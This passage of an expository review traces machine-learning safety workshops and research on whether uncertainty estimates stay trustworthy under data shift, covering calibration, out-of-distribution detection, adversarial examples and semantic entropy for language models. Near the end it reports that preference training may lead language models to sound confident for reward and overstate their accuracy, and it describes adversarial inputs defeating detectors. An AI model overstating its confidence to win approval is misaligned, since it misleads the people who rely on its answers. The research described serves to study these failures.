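| Monitoring | Main theme | Main theme | Listed question |
| Learning what people value | Question under adaptation | Main theme in the call, missing from the NeurIPS abstract | Listed question |
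| Reward hacking | Not listed | Not listed | Listed question |

Awareness, the part of the calls closest to predictive uncertainty, meant that a system should recognise its own limits and "signal when it is no longer able to make reliable predictions". The calls' questions included whether a system could identify strange inputs, act conservatively, and detect that its model might be wrong or badly calibrated.

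The first call already included a question under robustness about how to identify bad inputs, and one under adaptation about how a system could detect changes. The second call grouped such questions under one heading. It came out in September 2016, three months after "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" asked for models that can detect when they are performing badly, and Steinhardt worked on both the call and the paper. That may explain the new heading, although none of the calls gives a reason.

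The workshops' treatment of the human role changed more. Monitoring was no longer a main theme in 2017, although the call for the ICML 2017 workshop still listed it as a topic and placed all the others "in the context of the complex human factors" that affect how people use AI. The NIPS call suggests one motive, since its questions included how to deploy systems on a scale where human monitoring becomes "difficult or infeasible". Systems that people can't watch all the time have to alert them to problems.

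That is a riskier arrangement, because a system gives no warning of its confident mistakes.

### Safety for some readers, reliability for others

The organisers and their sponsors described the workshops differently. The first call doesn't contain the word "safety", though it stated the aim of keeping AI systems "robust and beneficial in the long run", wording close to the open letter's. In the NIPS call, the organisers promised to help guarantee "the safety of emerging high stakes applications" such as self-driving cars and surgical assistants. The 2017 call referred to reliability instead and, like the first, did not contain the word "safety".

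CSER described the 29 papers at the Barcelona workshop as work in AI safety, and said that such workshops "embed safety in the wider field" and give researchers somewhere to publish. In a post on the conference, the Future of Life Institute classed two other events as near-term safety and noted that the Barcelona workshop also covered long-term problems.

The two vocabularies probably helped, because a researcher who studied corrupted data could submit a paper on reliability without taking any view on superintelligence, and a sponsor who worried about superintelligence could count the same paper as progress. But this also makes the number of papers a poor guide to how many of the researchers were motivated by safety. Open Philanthropy had the same worry about the grants.

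### Neighbouring workshops

Gal and other researchers started a separate workshop series, Bayesian Deep Learning, at the same NIPS conference in December 2016. It focused on a family of methods, whereas Steinhardt's calls listed problems without recommending a particular method.

Two workshops in 2019 had "safe" in their titles. *Safe Machine Learning* was held at ICLR, another large machine learning conference. UNSURE, short for "Uncertainty for Safe Utilization of Machine Learning in Medical Imaging", was for medical imaging researchers. Its title links uncertainty to safety, as Gal's thesis did.

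The 2019 ICML workshop Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning was narrower than Steinhardt's series. Its call for papers covered learning algorithms that withstand changes in the data or detect out-of-distribution examples, ways to estimate and calibrate a network's confidence, defences against corrupted inputs, and applications such as self-driving cars and medical imaging. That list includes robustness and awareness but not human monitoring, human values or reward hacking. The narrower scope had an advantage, because a researcher can test calibration or detection on a standard dataset in an afternoon, while testing whether a person can supervise a system takes people and time.

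Dietterich worked on both sides of this divide. In the summer of 2016 he spoke at a MIRI colloquium on explaining a system's uncertainty, helped organise Steinhardt's first workshop, gave a keynote at another ICML workshop on anomaly detection the next day, and spoke at a White House event on safe AI four days after that. His slides for a later talk, *(Some) Steps Toward Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2021), list among his student collaborators Dan Hendrycks, who was first author of "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" that same year. The talk covered the guaranteed detection of new categories, but it began with research on why some human organisations run dangerous operations reliably. The first trait Dietterich listed for such organisations was a "preoccupation with failure".

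## Did the estimates stay trustworthy when the data changed?

Gal's thesis, the referral schemes in medicine and the Bayesian pipeline for cars all assumed that a model's uncertainty rises where the model fails. Between 2016 and 2019 several groups tested this assumption on standard datasets, first with familiar data and then with data they had deliberately changed.

### Overconfidence on familiar data

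In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) measured how far networks' confidence was from their accuracy on test data from the same population as the training data. They mainly used the *expected calibration error* (ECE). To compute it, they sorted predictions into bins by confidence, then averaged the gaps between each bin's average confidence and its accuracy, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. For example, if a network makes 600 predictions at about 95% confidence and gets 90% of them right, and 400 at about 70% confidence and gets 60% right, its ECE is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7 percentage points.

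On CIFAR-100, a set of small photos in 100 categories, an old five-layer design had an ECE of 4.9%. A 110-layer network was more accurate, but its ECE was 16.5%. Calibration got worse as networks grew deeper and wider, and as developers reduced the usual penalty on large weights. Guo and colleagues offered a plausible explanation, though they didn't claim to have proved it. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can lower its training loss further only by becoming more confident about them. In one training run, the error rate on test photos fell from 29% to 27% while the probabilities got worse.

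Their remedy, *temperature scaling*, is very simple. Developers divide every raw score by the same number T before applying softmax:

p(category k) = exp(score k / T) / [exp(score 1 / T) + exp(score 2 / T) + …]

They choose T using labelled examples held back from training. With two categories and a gap of 4 between their scores, the higher-scoring category ordinarily gets a probability of 98%. If T is 2, the gap shrinks to 2 and the probability falls to 88%. The highest score stays the highest, so the network's answers don't change. Temperature scaling cut the ECE of the 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3%, and that of a 152-layer network on ImageNet from 5.5% to 1.9%. Finding T took a fraction of a second. More elaborate methods mostly did no better on photos.

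Guo and colleagues' recalibration made it much harder to justify a computationally demanding Bayesian method for familiar data. But they assumed that the training, validation and test data came from the same distribution, so their results don't show whether a recalibrated network would stay calibrated in a hospital with a new scanner.

### Ranking the answers by softmax score

Referral only requires that wrong answers get lower scores than right ones. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) tested whether the highest softmax probability ranks inputs this way. They cited "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and wrote that estimating when a model is in error "is of great concern to AI Safety".

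For each test, the table gives the AUROC for distinguishing correctly classified inputs from misclassified ones, or familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. The last column gives the network's average confidence on the misclassified or unfamiliar inputs.

| Network trained on | Inputs it should doubt | AUROC | Average confidence on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photos | Photos it misclassified | 93% | 80% |
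| CIFAR-100 photos | Photos it misclassified | 87% | 66% |
| CIFAR-10 photos | Photos of scenes | 95% | 72% |
| Handwritten digits | Printed letters | 85% | 92% |
| Handwritten digits | Random noise | 90% | 91% |
| Newspaper text | Tweets | 80% | 81% |
| Newspaper text | Blog posts | 61% | 93% |

A network that reports 91% confidence in random noise is unreliable if its score is read as a probability. Ranking inputs by that score still separates noise from real digits fairly well, because the network is even more confident about the digits. Mild shifts can be harder to notice than drastic ones, since the worst result is for blog posts, which resemble newspaper text more closely than tweets do.

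The AUROC can also make a detector look more useful than it is. About 5% of the CIFAR-10 answers were wrong. If someone checked the least confident answers first, only about 43% of the checked answers would be wrong, averaged over the possible thresholds.

Hendrycks and Gimpel meant their softmax score as a baseline, and later methods beat it on particular tests. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) reported cutting the share of unfamiliar images that passed as familiar from 34.7% to 4.3%, with a threshold that let 95% of familiar images pass. But *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still called the softmax score a general-purpose baseline that is "nontrivial to surpass".

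### Eighty corruptions

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) compared the main methods on steadily worse test data. The team, mostly at Google, believed that nobody had yet made a rigorous, large-scale comparison of this kind.

For photos, the researchers used 16 types of corruption designed by Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich, including blur and noise. Each type came in five intensities, giving 80 corrupted versions of each test photo. The corruptions didn't change what a photo showed, so the researchers could keep the original labels and measure accuracy at every intensity. The safety argument required a model's confidence to fall as fast as its accuracy and its ECE to stay low throughout.

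They compared these methods:

- a single network with its ordinary softmax score
- the same network with temperature scaling, where T came from clean data
- Monte Carlo dropout
- a deep ensemble of ten networks
- variational inference, the Bayesian method from the retina benchmarks that gives each weight its own bell curve
- cheaper versions that applied dropout or variational inference only to the network's last layer

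They tuned most of the methods automatically, except on ImageNet. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) over all the corrupted versions of the data. A quarter of the corrupted versions gave results at least as bad as the values in the "upper quartile" columns.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
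| Single network | 12.7% | 28.8% | 10.2% | 16.4% |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9% | 18.0% | 7.2% | 12.9% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 3.4% | 17.4% | 4.3% | 10.9% |
| Deep ensemble | 3.7% | 11.0% | 3.2% | 5.3% |
| Variational inference | 6.4% | 18.7% | not run | not run |
| Last-layer dropout | 13.6% | 29.2% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

At low corruption intensities, most of the methods had similarly low ECEs. As the corruption got stronger, every method became less accurate and less well calibrated, so none of them behaved as the safety argument required. But calibration worsened at very different rates. On the harder ImageNet corruptions, the deep ensemble's ECE was about a third of the single network's.

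Temperature scaling lost much of its benefit because T is fixed before the data changes. Suppose a network gives its chosen category a lead of 4 on every photo. It is right 88% of the time on clean photos, so the developers set T to 2, which makes its stated confidence 88% as well. If it is right only 70% of the time in fog but still produces leads of 4, it will still report 88% confidence. The right T for foggy photos would be about 4.7, but the developers would need labelled foggy photos to find that out.

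The deep ensemble was also the most accurate method on corrupted photos. Ovadia and colleagues checked whether this was only because ten networks have more capacity than one. Doubling the filters in the single network and the dropout network made neither more accurate nor better calibrated under medium or strong corruption. An ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit of a larger one.

Dropout's results were more mixed than its ECEs suggest. On ImageNet it was better calibrated than the single network but had a worse median Brier score (0.754 compared with 0.733). The Brier score is the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the true outcome, so lower is better. Unlike the ECE, it also depends on how well a model tells cases apart, so dropout probably improved calibration but lost some of that ability. The benchmark also didn't test Osband's objection, which was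 about whether dropout's uncertainty shrinks as training data accumulate.

### Ads, text and bacteria

The ensemble did best on photos. Ovadia and colleagues also trained models to predict clicks on online ads from 37 million examples, then replaced a growing share of the categorical data with random values. Temperature scaling made calibration worse here, raising the single network's median ECE from 9.7% to 11.3%. The ensemble, at 10.0%, was no better calibrated than the single network, though it had a better Brier score at most levels of corruption. Dropout had the lowest median ECE, at 8.5%, and a better Brier score than the ensemble once more than 60% of the values were random.

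Variational inference did badly on the advertising data, with an ECE of 25.4%. On handwritten digits, it had been the least accurate method on normal images but the most robust when the researchers rotated or shifted them. Anyone who had tested only on digits would have picked it for robustness. Filos and colleagues had also criticized rankings based on small datasets.

Accuracy is meaningless for inputs outside the known categories, so the researchers checked whether confidence fell. When digit classifiers received pictures of letters, most methods still gave high-confidence answers. In a test closer to real use, classifiers learned to recognise ten kinds of bacteria from their DNA and then received a mixture of those ten and 60 unfamiliar kinds. Even the best method, the ensemble, was right on fewer than 65% of the answers it gave with at least 90% confidence.

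One limitation is that Balaji Lakshminarayanan, who had proposed deep ensembles, was one of the researchers, though they published their code and the models' predictions so others could check the result. A bigger limitation is that artificial blur is only a convenient substitute for the changes in data that matter in a hospital. In the retina benchmark of Band and colleagues, the deep ensemble was one of the methods whose performance got worse as they referred more of the Indian photos to experts.

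### Giving unfamiliar images a higher likelihood

All these methods use the classifier's output to assess an input. A more direct approach is to model the training images themselves and refuse to classify any image to which that model assigns a low probability. In the dog-breed example, a second model trained on dog photos would give the cat a low likelihood.

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested generative models, which learn a probability distribution over whole images. They trained a model called Glow on the CIFAR-10 photos of animals and vehicles, then showed it photos of house numbers from Google Street View. They expected Glow to give the house numbers a lower likelihood than new CIFAR-10 photos, but it gave them a higher one. The house numbers scored 2.39 bits per pixel value and the new CIFAR-10 photos 3.46, where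 fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. Each image contains 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so the difference is about 3,300 bits per image.

The effect also appeared with two other types of generative model and several other pairs of datasets. It did not occur in reverse: a Glow model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to the CIFAR-10 photos. Averaging five separately trained models barely changed the result, although Ovadia and colleagues later found this approach the most robust for classifiers.

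Nalisnick and colleagues traced the effect to contrast. The pixel values of the two collections have roughly the same averages, but those of the house numbers vary less. Suppose a model has learned that a pixel value follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The curve is highest at 0. New data with the same mean and a variance of only 0.25 will cluster near that peak, and their average log-likelihood will be higher by

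(1 − 0.25) / 2 = 0.375

or about 0.54 bits per value. Over 3,072 independent values, that comes to some 1,660 bits in favour of data that the model has never seen.

For a simplified version of Glow, they derived an approximate formula with the same structure. It multiplies the difference in variance for each colour by a number that cannot be negative, whatever the model's weights. Since the house-number images had lower variance in red, green and blue, further training could not have reversed the result. They confirmed the explanation by making images greyer, which raised their likelihood. Images of a single constant colour had the highest likelihood.

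An image can also have a high likelihood without being typical. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads. It is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails. Yet 100 heads would be a very strange result, because far more sequences contain a mix of heads and tails. Similarly, a model can give a plain grey image a higher likelihood than a typical image, even though it would almost never generate a plain grey one.

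Nalisnick and colleagues urged caution with likelihoods on unfamiliar inputs but did not rule out generative models, since other measures and training methods had worked. In *Machine Learning Safety* (2022), Hendrycks describes one such method, which he developed with Mantas Mazeika and Dietterich. Developers train a classifier on its normal categories and also on unrelated images, for which it must give every category the same probability. If the normal categories are cats and dogs and the unrelated images show rhinos and telephones, the classifier will also be less confident about, say, aeroplanes. According to the same thesis, generative models in 2016 detected anomalies hardly better than chance, and the softmax score outperformed them.

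### Certainty far from the data

Gal and Ghahramani had sketched in 2015 how softmax could give near certainty far from the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that this is close to unavoidable for the most common type of network. Its units, called ReLUs, output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The proof goes roughly like this:

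1. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions. Within each region, every raw score is a linear function of the input.
2. Multiply an input by a larger and larger number. Because there are finitely many regions and none of them curves back on itself, the input eventually enters one region and never leaves it.
3. From then on, the gap between the highest score and the others grows in proportion to the distance, and softmax turns a growing gap into a probability that approaches 100%.

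Under a mild condition on a ReLU network's weights, its confidence approaches 100% as almost any input is scaled up. Temperature scaling doesn't prevent this, because dividing the gap between the logits by a constant only means the input has to be scaled further to reach the same confidence. Rejecting inputs with low confidence scores doesn't help either, since the network is most confident on these inputs.

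The theorem applies to inputs of unlimited size, but pixel values have a maximum, so Hein and colleagues also tested it on images. They scaled up random noise until ordinary networks were 99.9% confident, then clipped the values to the valid range. The networks were still more than 95% confident on between 98.7% and 99.9% of the resulting images, depending on the dataset.

Hein and colleagues then trained networks to give every class equal probability on noise images and on the most misleading variations of them. This did not increase the error rate on CIFAR-10, and it lowered the average confidence on house numbers from 80% to 26%. On photos from CIFAR-100, which show other objects in the same style, the average confidence stayed at 76%. The training therefore helped with images that look very different from the CIFAR-10 photos, but not with similar photos of unfamiliar objects. Hein and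 colleagues used one set of parameters for every test, whereas the 2017 method that had cut the share of missed images to 4.3% used a different set for each test dataset. Someone running a real system can't choose parameters that way, because nobody knows beforehand which unusual inputs will arrive.

The theorem applies to single networks, so a deep ensemble can still signal uncertainty far from the data if its members disagree there.

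### Inputs that someone has chosen

An *adversarial example* is an input altered slightly, usually too little for a person to notice, to make a network misclassify it. Hein and colleagues found that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network was almost 100% confident about such inputs. Using confidence to tell them from ordinary photos gave an AUROC of 3.4%, meaning that the altered photo nearly always got the higher confidence. Their training method raised the AUROC to 51.2%, which is about chance level.

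Detectors designed to catch adversarial examples did not solve the problem. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten from seven recent papers. Many failed even when the attacker knew nothing about the detector, and all ten failed when the attacker took it into account. Carlini and Wagner concluded that the properties researchers had thought were inherent in adversarial examples were not.

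This limits the safety argument to unintended shifts, such as fog. An attacker deliberately looks for inputs that a network gets wrong with high confidence, and can also target the uncertainty measure itself. According to Hendrycks, the defence with the best record is to include adversarial examples in training, which makes a network more resistant to them without requiring it to detect an attack.

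### Does the 2019 ordering still hold?

Later tests have mostly confirmed Ovadia and colleagues' finding about temperature scaling. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that temperature scaling and similar methods improve the calibration of newer image models on familiar data and under mild corruption. The methods lose their effect as the shift gets stronger, and under severe shift they can make calibration worse. Even under severe shift, newer models had a lower ECE than older ones after these adjustments. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) found a trade-off between calibration on familiar data and on shifted data, so a developer who picks a method by its results on familiar data may pick the wrong one for shifted data.

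Deep ensembles are harder to judge because developers now build models differently. In 2019 each member of an ensemble learned from scratch, but developers now usually download a large pretrained model and adjust it to their task. *Asymmetric Duos* (2025) argues that ensembles are often impractical in this setting because adjusting and running several large models takes too much computing, and models that start from the same weights tend to end up too similar for their disagreement to mean much.

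*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested satellite-image models under increasing cloud, using an ensemble that needs less compute because it consists of several small classifiers on top of one pretrained model. Temperature scaling made essentially no difference to calibration under cloud. For one pretrained model, the ensemble lowered the ECE by 0.9 percentage points under light cloud and by 2.6 under moderate cloud, but raised it by 2.7 under the heaviest. The small classifiers received the same features, so they may have made the same mistakes. A last layer based on Gaussian processes, which are statistical models that become less certain away from their data, roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud at similar accuracy. Ovadia and colleagues had tried a layer of this kind on CIFAR-10 and found no advantage.

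The 2019 ranking is therefore still a reasonable guide for moderately sized networks trained separately. For adjusted copies of one large model, ensembles are much less certain to rank first, and the choice of original model may matter as much as the uncertainty method. Hendrycks's thesis also supports this, since first training a network on a large general dataset improved both its calibration and its detection of unfamiliar inputs.

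Researchers still use the graded corruptions. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) proposes a new calibration method and reports a lower ECE than most competing methods at every intensity on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Under shift, the method improved AUROC over an ordinary model by an average of only 1.31%.

### Language models

The same paper also tests a language model, Llama3-8B. The researchers trained it further on one set of school science questions, then tested it on harder ones and on two other sets. They report that their method kept the model's calibration effective under this shift. Calibration is easy to test with multiple-choice questions because the model divides its probability among a few listed answers, much as an image classifier does.

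Free text is harder, because the probability a language model assigns to each next word partly reflects choices of wording. The model splits its probability among "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra", though all three are the same answer. *Semantic entropy*, developed by Gal's group at Oxford, involves asking the model the same question many times, grouping the answers that mean the same thing, and calculating the entropy of the groups. If ten differently worded answers all name Canberra, the semantic entropy is 0 bits, although the entropy of the ten sentences would be 3.3 bits. If six name Canberra, three Sydney and one Melbourne, the semantic entropy is 1.3 bits, and a person should probably check the answer.

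Semantic entropy resembles Monte Carlo dropout in that one trained model answers repeatedly and the spread of its answers is used to measure uncertainty. It also has a similar weakness. A model that makes up a different date each time gets a high score, but one that has learned a false date and repeats it ten times gets 0 bits. Semantic entropy therefore detects guessing much better than it detects firmly learned errors.

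Training may also push models towards confident errors. Kalai and colleagues trace false statements to a classification problem, since a model that can't reliably tell true statements from false ones will produce some false ones. Their argument that tests reward guessing applies to many prominent benchmarks. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited benchmarks, including GPQA and SWE-bench, that mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for expressing uncertainty. On these benchmarks, a model that is right and says it is 30% sure gets the same score as one that is right and claims to be certain. An ordinary image classifier, by contrast, is trained with a proper scoring rule, which rewards accurate probabilities.

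Developers often train language models to produce answers that human judges like, and judges often prefer a fluent, confident answer to a hedged one. The same paper also argues that models then learn to sound confident because it earns more reward than being accurate, and that they systematically overestimate how likely they are to be right. If this training also makes a model give one confident answer where its answers used to vary, semantic entropy would fall even though the model had learned nothing.
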